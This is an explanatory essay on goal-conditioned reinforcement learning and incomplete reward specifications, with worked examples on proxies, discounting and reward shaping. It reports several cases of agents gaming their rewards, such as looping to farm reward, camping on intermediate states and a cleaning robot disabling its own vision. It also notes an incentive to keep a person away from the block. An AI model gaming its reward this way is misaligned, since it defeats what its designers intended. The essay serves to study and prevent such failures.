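# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning as a response to incomplete reward specifications

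## Background: rewards, proxies and goals

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach whichever state a person specifies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total score. Designers seldom capture everything they care about in that rule, so the agent may learn behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. A goal-conditioned agent instead gets a description of the desired end state, often a photograph, and learns to reach it. This saves the designer much of the work of writing rewards. It is less clear how far it solves the problem of what the reward leaves out, because someone must still choose the goal, and training still needs some way to measure whether the agent has reached it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated navigation and simulated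 robot arms, with fewer experiments on real robots.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which models a world that moves in discrete steps. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps adds only about 3.7 to the total.

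A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and J(π) is the policy's average return. Training searches for a policy with a high J(π). Many methods also learn a value function V(s), the average return from state s onwards, or Q(s, a), the average return from state s when the first action is a. Yu and colleagues point out that the environment determines the states S, actions A and transition function T. A designer has to specify the reward, often from only a verbal description of the task.

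Suppose a robot has to move a block to a mark on the floor of a house. The house has two rooms, west and east, with a single door at the north end of the wall between them. The block starts in the west room, against that wall, and the mark is just on the other side. So the block is less than a metre from the mark in a straight line, but 20 steps from it through the door. The robot can grip the block and slide it along the floor in any direction, but cannot lift it. A vase stands on the shortest route, between the door and the mark. The block will knock the vase over unless the robot goes around it, which makes the trip 24 steps. Just south of the mark, the floor drops at a ledge. If the block slides off, the robot cannot get it back up. A camera on the ceiling covers both rooms.

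*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, and argues that it will probably knock over a vase in its path if it earns reward only for moving the box. The vase has become a common example in the safety literature. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a grid puzzle, based on the game Sokoban, in which the agent can make a mistake that cannot be undone. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal tile, and the shorter path there pushes a box to a place from which the agent cannot move it back.

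### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward R would score outcomes exactly as the designer values them. In the house, it would account for the delivered block, the broken vase, the gouge in the door frame and things nobody has thought of yet. The agent trains on the proxy reward R̃, which only approximates R. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise. They give the example of a recommender system whose engineers want to improve users' well-being but use clicks or watch time because well-being is hard to measure.

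An incomplete reward specification is a proxy that leaves out something the designer cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this with a person who cares about L attributes of the world and an agent whose reward depends on only J of them, where J < L. They call the rest the unmentioned attributes. In their worked example, the designers of a content platform care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the reward includes only the first two. Their other example is King Midas, whose wish covered gold but left out food.

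A proxy may also cover every concern and still be wrong. Pan and colleagues give the example of a traffic planner who cares about commuting time and about the carbon emissions from hard acceleration. The proxy is misweighted if it penalizes acceleration too little. It can also measure a concern by the wrong quantity, for example by using average speed in place of commuting time. When the researchers made this substitution in a traffic simulator, small policy networks learned to let cars merge onto the highway, but larger ones learned to stop the cars on the on-ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast and left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

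The line between omission and bad measurement is not sharp. Pan and colleagues have no separate class for omissions, and they put a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost under the wrong-quantity heading, although it is incomplete by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's definition. Their example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, and so pushes congestion into local streets, could be called either a measurement error or a missing term. The distinction is still useful because a designer who has listed every concern but weighted them wrongly can adjust the weights, while a missing term has no weight to adjust.

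The list is also unlikely ever to be complete. A designer can easily add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues note that there are many kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot might short out or a wall it might damage. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel with contracts between people, which have gaps even when they are carefully drafted, and concludes that perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible".

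Reward hacking is what happens when an agent does better by the proxy and worse by the true reward. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups and never follows the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. The pair R and R̃ is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

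J_R̃(π) < J_R̃(π′) and J_R(π) > J_R(π′),

so that a switch from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Not every omission has this effect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Let the proxy give 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. No set of rooms then beats another on the proxy while losing to it on the true reward, so the missing kitchen does no harm in this sense. Now drop the bedroom from the proxy as well. Cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, and loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. (This is for a robot that picks a fixed set of rooms; if it may also randomise, harmless omissions become much rarer.)

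The test is strict because a single bad pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no training run would ever move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Hacking occurs when the optimal policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as the less strict of the two. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly, for an agent that games its objective, such as a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. They class the broken vase as a "negative side effect". Both behaviours fit the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

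For the block, a designer might plausibly write this proxy:

R̃(s, a, s′) = 10 · 1(block on the mark in s′) + 1(block nearer the mark in s′ than in s) − 0.1

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The agent earns 10 points for delivery, which ends the episode. The middle term rewards it along the way, and the small penalty per step is meant to make it finish sooner.

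R̃ has at least two faults. The first is that its middle term rewards every approach but doesn't penalise retreat, so the robot can slide the block one step away from the mark and one step back forever. With γ = 0.99, this shuttling returns about 40 points. Delivery in 20 steps would return at most 25, even if every step counted as progress. Some steps don't, because the block starts just behind the wall and the first steps towards the door increase its straight-line distance from the mark. Removing the middle term removes the reward for shuttling, but R̃ still has the second fault, which is that it has no term for the vase. The short route now returns 6.4 points and the way round returns 5.8, so a well-trained robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

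### Goals in place of rewards

Goal-conditioned learning adds a set G of possible goals to the model. In the simplest case a goal is a state, so G is S or a subset of it. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), which takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs, and the value function becomes V(s, g), the average return from s when the goal is g. If the policy has learned well enough, the user can apply it to many tasks by changing g, without changing the network.

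Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning goes back at least to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). Standard methods such as Q-learning could already handle changing goals, but they did not use the special structure of the problem. Kaelbling's algorithm, DG-learning, used this structure to transfer knowledge from one goal to another, and it outperformed Q-learning in a moderately large synthetic environment.

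Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to neural networks in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. They write the value as V(s, g; θ), where θ is the parameters of a single network covering all states and goals. They hoped that nearby goals would have similar values, as nearby states do, so that the network could estimate values for goals it had never trained on. In one experiment, they trained a network only on goals in three rooms of a small four-room grid world, and the learned values were good enough to guide the agent to goals in the fourth. Generalizing was easier because the experimenters supplied correct values for training and included the fourth room's squares as states, though never as goals.

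Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning still uses rewards, but each goal defines its own reward function. Schaul and colleagues use a goal indicator reward, which gives the agent 1 when it enters the goal state and 0 otherwise. In a large or continuous world, an agent rarely reaches the exact goal state, so some tolerance is necessary. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) uses a distance d(s, g) and a small threshold ε. The agent gets 0 until d(s, g) < ε, then gets 1, and the episode ends. The designer no longer writes rewards by hand but now relies on a distance function, which determines what counts as success.

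### Encoders and latent spaces

If the state were a short list of coordinates, a designer could easily write down some distance between states. But robots mostly have cameras, and the goal is often a picture. The obvious way to compare two pictures is to take the square root of the sum of squared differences in pixel brightness. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, reject this measure because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images.

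The distance between pictures can be a poor measure of progress, as the house example shows. Suppose the ceiling camera produces a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The floor has brightness 0.5, the block is a black square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the robot is out of view. The goal picture shows the block on the mark. If the block is anywhere else, without overlap, 200 pixels differ by 0.5 each (100 where the block is and 100 where it ought to be), and the Euclidean distance is √50, or about 7.1. This distance is the same whether the block is right beside the mark or in the far corner of the other room, so the agent can't use it to tell whether it is moving the block closer. If the block is exactly on the mark but a lamp brightens every pixel by 0.08, the distance is 8, which is greater than when the block is in the wrong room under the original light.

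An encoder is a network that turns an observation s, such as a camera image, into a much shorter vector of numbers, z = e(s). These vectors lie in the latent space, and the latent distance between a state and a goal g is the distance between e(s) and e(g). Nair and colleagues train their encoder as part of a variational autoencoder, which trains it together with a second network, the decoder, so that the decoder can rebuild the image from the vector. The vector is much too short to hold every pixel. The hope is that it will hold things like the position of the block, and that distances between vectors will then be more meaningful than distances between images.

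Even when positions are recorded perfectly, "near" can be defined in more than one way. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues observe that a state can be close to a goal in straight-line distance but far from it under the dynamics of the environment, as when the block is behind the wall. Because of the ledge, the block can also go from the mark to the lower floor in one step but can never return, so distance under the dynamics depends on direction. Some methods therefore learn to estimate the number of steps between two states, called the temporal distance, rather than how similar the states are.

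With an encoder in hand, the designer can state the block task without assigning any points. She puts the block on the mark herself, takes a picture with the ceiling camera and gives the picture to the agent as g. The policy π(a | s, g) receives the current camera image as s, a simplification that Nair and colleagues also make, since an image may not show everything that matters about the state. In place of R̃ the agent trains on

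r(s, g) = −d(e(s), e(g)),

which rises towards zero as the current image approaches the goal picture in latent space, or on the indicator version, which gives 1 once that distance falls below ε. If the designer later wants the block beside the door, she takes another picture. The hand-written R̃ has the mark built into two of its three terms, so she would have to write those again.

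## What a goal-conditioned agent maximises

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats goal-conditioned learning as ordinary reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, because each goal has its own reward function. The agent is trained to maximise its average return over goals drawn from some distribution.

A user who names a goal state has far fewer reward functions to choose from than the designer of an ordinary reward. In a world of 100 states, the designer can assign any number to each state, but the user can choose among only 100 reward functions, each positive at a single state. Every reward on states is a weighted sum of those 100, but the user can't combine them, so some tasks can't be expressed as a goal state.

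### The goal indicator reward

For a goal g, the goal indicator reward is

r_g(s) = (1 − γ) · 1[s = g],

where the factor 1 − γ only sets the scale. Without it, an agent that sat at the goal forever would collect 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 100 when γ = 0.99. With it, the total is exactly 1. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, use this reward, and the value of a policy is then

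V(s, g) = (1 − γ) · [P(s₀ = g) + γP(s₁ = g) + γ²P(s₂ = g) + …],

where P(sₜ = g) is the probability that the agent is at the goal after t steps.

This sum is a probability. If a clock starts when the agent does and has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, it stops at exactly step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, which is the weight on P(sₜ = g) in the formula. So V(s, g) is the probability that the agent is at the goal when the clock stops, or the discounted probability of being at the goal. The clock runs for 9 steps on average with γ = 0.9, and for 99 with γ = 0.99.

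For continuous worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues replace the indicator with the probability density of reaching the goal at the next step. They prefer this reward to a tolerance around the goal because it doesn't require anyone to specify a distance.

### Arriving and staying

The reward above accrues at every step the agent spends at the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the resulting objective as training the policy to "go to that goal and stay there". Many papers use a different objective, in which the episode ends on arrival and the agent collects a single reward of 1. Let T be the number of steps until the agent first reaches g, with T = ∞ if it never does. The value is then

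V(s, g) = E[γᵀ], with γ^∞ = 0.

In *GTRL*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) interpret this as the probability of reaching the goal before the episode is cut off, if each step has a 1 − γ chance of a cut-off. An agent trained to arrive must have reached the goal by the cut-off, while an agent trained to stay must be at the goal when the cut-off happens.

Myers and colleagues point out that the two values agree when the agent can remain at the goal indefinitely. If it arrives after H steps and stays, both equal γ^H. They differ when it leaves or can't hold its position. In the example of the block and the mark beside the ledge, with γ = 0.99, both values are 0.818 if the robot delivers the block in 20 steps and leaves it there. If its next push sends the block over the ledge, the arriving value is still 0.818, because the episode ended on delivery, but the staying value drops to 0.008,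 because the block spent only one step on the mark.

In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in simulation. They trained agents only to reach a goal, then ran each test episode for 1,000 steps and recorded whether the agent reached the goal and how long it spent there. With the deepest network, a humanoid reached its target every time, but it did so by lunging at full speed and falling over, and it spent almost no time there. An arm that had to push a cube to a goal position succeeded about 90% of the time by hitting the cube so hard that it overshot. Increasing the network's depth from 4 to 32 layers raised the humanoid's success rate from below 40% to 100%, but its time at the goal stayed negligible.

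The researchers then changed the objective so that the arm had to match the goal for 20 steps in a row and the humanoid for 32. The humanoid learned to slow down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps at its target. The choice of objective mattered much less for a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze. Trained only to arrive, it overshot slightly, turned back and still spent more than 800 steps at the goal. So training an agent only to arrive can be enough when its body or the object comes to rest easily.

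Under the staying objective, the agent loses reward if the owner later picks up the block, so a policy that kept her away from it would score higher. The arriving objective doesn't create this incentive because the episode is already over by then.

### From value to temporal distance

In a deterministic world, the arriving value gives the temporal distance directly. Each action has one outcome, so a policy that always takes the same action in the same state reaches the goal after a fixed number of steps. As γ is below 1, the best policy takes the shortest route. If that route has d(s, g) steps, the optimal value is V(s, g) = γ^d(s, g), and taking the logarithm to base γ gives

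d(s, g) = log_γ V(s, g) = ln V(s, g) / ln γ.

With γ = 0.9, a goal six steps away has a value of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531, and log₀.₉ 0.531 ≈ 6. An agent that has learned the values has therefore also learned how many steps away each goal is.

Park, Mann and Levine (2025) define temporal distance by this formula in *Dual Goal Representations*, but in their experiments they gave the agent −1 at every step until it reached the goal and 0 at the goal, because this worked better. With this reward, the value becomes −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), or −4.69 for the goal six steps away. This is the old value shifted and rescaled, so it ranks policies in the same order.

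When outcomes are random, the logarithm no longer equals the number of steps. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The goal is one step from the first place and ten steps from the second, so the whole trip takes either 2 or 11 steps. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.938 and the distance given by the logarithm is 6.4, slightly less than the average of 6.5 steps.

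The difference grows as γ falls. Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the value is at least γ raised to the average number of steps, and that the two are equal only if the arrival time never varies. An agent can therefore score better on a route of unpredictable length. With γ = 0.9, the teleporter is worth 0.562 and a route that always takes six steps is worth 0.531, so the agent takes the teleporter although it is slower on average.

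### Speed against certainty

The objective also determines how much risk the agent takes to save time, even if the designer never thought about it. Suppose one route to a goal takes eight steps and always works, while another takes four steps and works 70% of the time, but otherwise leaves the agent permanently stuck.

| Route | Value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, eight steps | γ⁸ | 0.430 | 0.923 |
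| Risky, four steps | 0.7 · γ⁴ | 0.459 | 0.672 |

With γ = 0.9 the agent takes the risky route, and with γ = 0.99 it takes the sure one. It switches at a γ of about 0.915, where γ⁴ = 0.7. With γ = 0.9, there is a 57% chance that the clock stops before an eight-step trip is over, so the extra four steps reduce the chance of reaching the goal in time by more than a 30% risk of getting stuck does. If the agent can remain at the goal, the staying objective gives the same numbers.

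More generally, an agent will accept any chance of permanent failure below 1 − γⁿ to save n steps. With γ = 0.99, that limit is about 4% for saving four steps and 63% for saving a hundred. A designer who wants success to count for more than speed must therefore raise γ as the task gets longer. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the bound γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H), which keeps the discounted value within ξ of the true probability of success when an episode lasts at most H steps. Keeping the gap below five percentage points requires a γ of about 0.994 for eight steps and about 0.99995 for a thousand.

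Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens as γ approaches 1. If p is a policy's probability of success and L is the average length of its successful attempts, its return is approximately

p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

When 1 − γ is small enough, the agent maximises p first and uses L only to break ties. For any finite set of policies, some γ below 1 achieves this, but how close to 1 it must be depends on the world and the policies. Ayoub and colleagues applied the idea to language models that solve mathematics problems, treating a correct final answer as the goal and each token of reasoning as a step. Discounting shortened the answers substantially, and accuracy matched that of undiscounted training.

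A high γ does less to fix the staying objective when the agent can't remain at the goal. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) gives an example in which the agent must keep returning to certain states. Action A earns an average reward of 1/2 per step. Action B earns 1 per step with probability α, and otherwise the agent falls into a state it can never leave. As γ approaches 1, an agent with the usual discounting takes action B whenever α is above 1/2, because B gives it more time in the rewarded states on average, even though A is more likely to satisfy the task.

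The designer can also drop the discount and state the priorities explicitly. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers worlds in which every policy has some chance of getting stuck. Every policy's expected cost of reaching the goal is then infinite, so cost alone can't rank them. The paper's solution is to choose the policy with the highest probability of success and break ties by expected cost over successful attempts only. Discounting avoids the infinity because a failed attempt contributes 0, which is also why γ determines how much failure counts against a policy.

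### How this differs from an ordinary reward maximiser

The user can change a goal-conditioned agent's goal at run time, whereas an agent trained on a hand-written reward R̃ needs retraining for each new destination.

One policy therefore serves many tasks and can use what it learns about doors and walls in all of them. The designer still chooses which goals the agent practises and how often. This choice wouldn't affect a perfect policy, which does as well as possible on each goal separately. But a network of limited size has to trade off performance between goals, and it will tend to do better on those that come up often in training.

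The designer also doesn't have to assign rewards to intermediate states. The agent gets nothing for bringing the block closer, so shuttling it back and forth, which earned about 40 points under R̃, now earns zero. This removes one way of getting the reward wrong, but the agent can still break a vase without penalty if the goal concerns only the block.

Finally, the return for every goal (or for the region within a tolerance of it, if the world is continuous) lies between 0 and 1. Any reward with a maximum has a bounded discounted return, but this bound is useful because the value is a probability. *SUN* (2026) proves that under the arriving objective, the chance of reaching the goal within n steps is at least V − γⁿ⁺¹. For example, if V = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the agent has at least a 79% chance of arriving within 20 steps. A return of 6.4 under R̃ gives no such guarantee unless someone works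 out how the bonuses and penalties produced it.

### Replacing the indicator with a distance

Most of these differences depend on the reward being an indicator. If the designer instead uses r(s, g) = −d(s, g), where d is some measured distance, the reward is dense again, meaning that it scores every state along the way. The goal can still change at run time, but if d is a poor measure, the best-scoring behaviour can be the wrong one.

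Suppose, for example, that the block behind the wall starts 0.8 metres from the mark in a straight line, that each step moves it half a metre, and that the reward at every step is minus the straight-line distance. On the 20-step trip through the door, the distance first climbs to about 4.6 metres. With γ = 0.9, the whole trip returns −20.9 and leaving the block against the wall forever returns −8, so the best policy is to leave it there. With γ = 0.99, the trip returns −47.2 and waiting returns −80, so the best policy is to deliver the block. Under the indicator, waiting returns 0 and delivery returns more than 0 for any γ, so the best policy is always to deliver the block.

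Even when the best policy reaches the goal, the agent may not learn that policy. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) scored only the last state of each episode, giving 1 for success and otherwise minus the distance to the goal, so reaching the goal always scored highest. But in a simulated maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, an agent trained on the distance got stuck in a corridor and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* (2020) describes a similar trap, at most 10 moves from the start on a map where the goal is more than 80 moves away, and the agent with a distance reward ended up there.

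The indicator avoids such traps but gives the agent nothing to learn from until it reaches a goal. In Trott and colleagues' maze, a method that learned from the indicator by relabelling past attempts reached the goal in only one run out of five. This is the main reason designers go back to distance-based rewards despite the risks.

The sign of a dense reward also matters. Durugkar and colleagues tested a method whose reward was positive near the goal, and it failed to learn in tasks that ended when the agent reached the goal. They suspect the agent hovered close to the goal to keep collecting reward, much like the robot that shuttles the block. When they rescaled the reward so that it was always negative, the method worked about as well as their own.

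How well a negative distance works as a reward depends on whether the distance matches the number of steps to the goal. In Durugkar and colleagues' grid world, the agent had to walk around a room to find the doorway. When rewarded with negative straight-line distance, it never reached the goal, even with up to five times as much experience as their own method had. On a simulated Fetch robot arm, where straight-line distance is proportional to the number of steps, the same kind of reward made learning much faster than the indicator reward did on three of four tasks. It made little difference on the fourth, in which the arm had to strike an object so that it slid to a stop near the goal.

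## Which reward errors a stated goal avoids, and which it keeps

Naming a goal state rules out only some of the errors that a hand-written reward can contain. Pan and colleagues sort reward errors into three types: wrong weights, a wrong concept (such as average speed in place of commuting time), and wrong scope, where the reward measures the right thing in only part of the world.

### Wrong weights, wrong concepts, wrong scope

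Pan and colleagues tested when these errors do harm by building nine faulty proxies in four simulators: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, an insulin pump for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, made the networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, and scored every agent on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different strategy at some size.

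| Type of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the types of error, and whether a proxy counts as harmless depends on what the researchers varied. The table lists a Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless, but longer training on such a proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A proxy can also correlate with the true reward and still be hacked, since the correlation was clearly positive in most of the cases where agents hacked the proxy.

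In the insulin pump example, the proxy reward captured the wrong concept. It was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient without much money. Larger networks reduced this risk further, but they used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after subtracting the savings from avoided emergency visits, at about $1,350 each.

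Pan and colleagues didn't train agents on goal states, so their results don't show whether goals would have helped, but there is a simple argument that goals avoid wrong weights. A goal indicator has a single positive number, and changing it to another positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so there are no reward weights to get wrong. However, the designer can't express a trade-off. A traffic planner who wants short commutes and gentle acceleration could name "every car has left the on-ramp" as the goal, but then acceleration has no weight at all, which is worse than too little. The discount factor γ also acts as a weight she didn't intend to set, because it determines how much certainty of reaching the goal the agent gives up for speed.

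A stated goal avoids rewarding the wrong concept if what the designer cares about is a state. If the goal is "every car at its destination", an agent that strands cars on the ramp never reaches it, however fast the highway traffic moves. But the cost of insulin accumulates over time, so a target blood-sugar level would leave it out, just as the risk measure did. The test for whether the agent has reached the goal can also rest on a wrong concept, as the latent distance sometimes does.

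Scope errors remain, and in one respect a goal makes them worse. A goal given as a photograph omits anything the camera can't see. A goal state also describes only the end of the episode, so it omits anything earlier that leaves no trace in the final state.

### Rewards the agent can collect twice

The hand-written reward R̃ had a fault that fits none of these types neatly: the robot could earn points forever by shuttling the block back and forth. Checkpoints cause the same trouble. Suppose the designer pays 1 whenever the block enters the doorway, to encourage the robot, and 3 for delivery, which ends the episode. The robot can slide the block out of the doorway and back in two steps. Counting from the first payment, this loop returns

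1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²),

which is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 when γ = 0.9. Even if the mark were only one step from the doorway, taking the first payment and then delivering the block would return 1 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.7. The robot faces the same choice each time the block is back in the doorway, so it never finishes.

The designer could raise the reward for delivery. With the mark one step away, that reward would have to exceed 4.7 when γ = 0.9 and 49.7 when γ = 0.99 for delivery to be worth more than circling. A long task needs a higher γ if success is to count for more than speed, but a higher γ also makes loops more valuable. Under a goal indicator, the loop is worth 0 and each extra circuit multiplies the value of the later delivery by γ², so the robot has no reason to circle.

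This protection comes from the indicator reward. Giving the agent a goal as an input isn't enough, as Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) found in *OVRL-v2* when they trained agents to navigate simulated buildings. Each agent received a photograph and had to stop within a metre of where it was taken. The researchers began with a reward from earlier work that gave 5 for stopping close enough, another 5 for facing the goal when stopping, a bonus for every reduction in walking distance, and a penalty of 0.01 per step. Inside the one-metre circle, it also rewarded turning towards the goal, in proportion to the angle, but there was no penalty for turning away outside the circle.

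After 300 million steps of training, the agent exploited the reward term for turning towards the goal. It entered the circle, turned to look at the goal, left, turned back and entered again, and it never ended the episode. A quarter-turn towards the goal gave a reward of about 1.6, while a perfect stop gave 10 but only once, and an episode could last 1,000 steps. The training reward rose steeply, and the success rate in unfamiliar buildings dropped sharply.

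Yadav and colleagues repaired the reward with a result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Over any path the intermediate terms cancel, so only the potentials of the first and last states matter. In the house, let the potential be 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, entering pays 0.9. Leaving one step later costs 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so a circuit earns exactly nothing. The checkpoint still gives an early signal that the robot is on the right track.

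For the navigating agent, the repair was to treat the angle to the goal as 180 degrees everywhere outside the circle. An agent that leaves the circle then loses all the reward it gained by turning. (The repaired reward omits the factor γ, so an agent that discounts future reward can still gain a little from each loop, but the agents no longer exploited this.) With the largest network, the success rate rose from 76.5% to 82.0%, and the agent took much shorter paths. With an older and smaller network, the repair shortened the paths but left the success rate about the same. Yadav and colleagues suspect that nobody had noticed the flaw because it shows only in larger experiments. That would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks exploit errors that smaller ones do not.

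### Means treated as ends

A checkpoint is a means to an end, and paying for it tells the agent that it is valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how little of this it takes to ruin a policy. Their example has three states:

- The common state has a true reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
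- The instrumental state has a true reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
- The terminal state has a large true reward M, and it always leads back to the common state.

The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. An agent that always moves on therefore earns (20 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can earn.

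Suppose the proxy gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because the agent must pass through it to reach anything good. Staying there earns 1 per step under the proxy, while the full cycle earns only 21/102 ≈ 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can get in this world. Even a proxy reward of 0.2, a hundredth of the terminal state's reward, would keep it there.

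The paper's theorem covers proxies that blend reward and value, (1 − β)r + βV, up to scale and a constant. V(s) measures how much better than average the agent can expect to do from state s onwards. For any fixed β above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the best policy for the proxy has a true average reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state world, but they say other environments should also be vulnerable when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily remain in unrewarding states on the way to them.

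They argue that such blends of reward and value are common. Designers reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. Rewards learned from human choices also include value, because people choose partly by what they expect to happen next. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

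A pure goal indicator lacks this fault because it rewards only the goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives chess as an example where such a reward is accurate: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player protects the queen only to win, so protecting it needs no separate reward. In the three-state world, an indicator on the terminal state gives the agent 1/102 per step for the full cycle and 0 for staying in the instrumental state, so the agent always moves on. Because the indicator doesn't reflect whether the goal is worth reaching, the agent would move on even if M were less than 1, when the trip loses more true reward than it gains and the agent should not set out at all.

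If the designer replaces the indicator with a distance, the fault can return. Suppose the reward is minus the expected number of steps to the terminal state, so that it is −101 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and 0 in the terminal state. The full cycle then averages about −99 per step, while staying in the instrumental state averages −1, so the agent stays one step short of the goal. This happens even though the distance is accurate, because the agent can't remain at the goal and is far from it again after leaving. If the episode ended on arrival, the agent would go to the goal.

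A designer can also confuse means with ends when she chooses the goal. If she gives the robot a picture of the block in the doorway because she thinks of the doorway as the hard part, the robot will take the block there and leave it. The indicator reward prevents hidden rewards for intermediate states, but it doesn't prevent the designer from choosing an intermediate state as the goal.

### Attributes that nobody mentions

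An omission can do harm even if the agent can't collect any reward twice. Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows this under these premises. The person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, and each attribute k has a lowest possible value b_k. Resources are limited, so a feasible state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. The proxy is also continuous, but it depends only on the J < L attributes that the designer mentions, and it rises strictly with each of them. The agent keeps improving the proxy until no further improvement is possible. If the world then settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute k has fallen to b_k.

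The proof uses an exchange argument. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its lowest value, the agent could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the world could not yet have settled.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content platform, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. An agent that is rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality raises these two to 7.1 each and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero. The total drops to 14.1, which is a loss but not a disaster, and the paper notes that the final state in Theorem 1 need not be bad. Its second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, every large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least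 one attribute left out of the reward must be able to fall very far.

A goal indicator doesn't meet the theorem's premises, because it isn't a strictly increasing proxy. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the goal and stays there. Once the block is on the mark, the agent gains nothing by taking resources from anything else, so the exchange argument doesn't apply. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a goal-conditioned agent will reduce everything its goal omits to the minimum.

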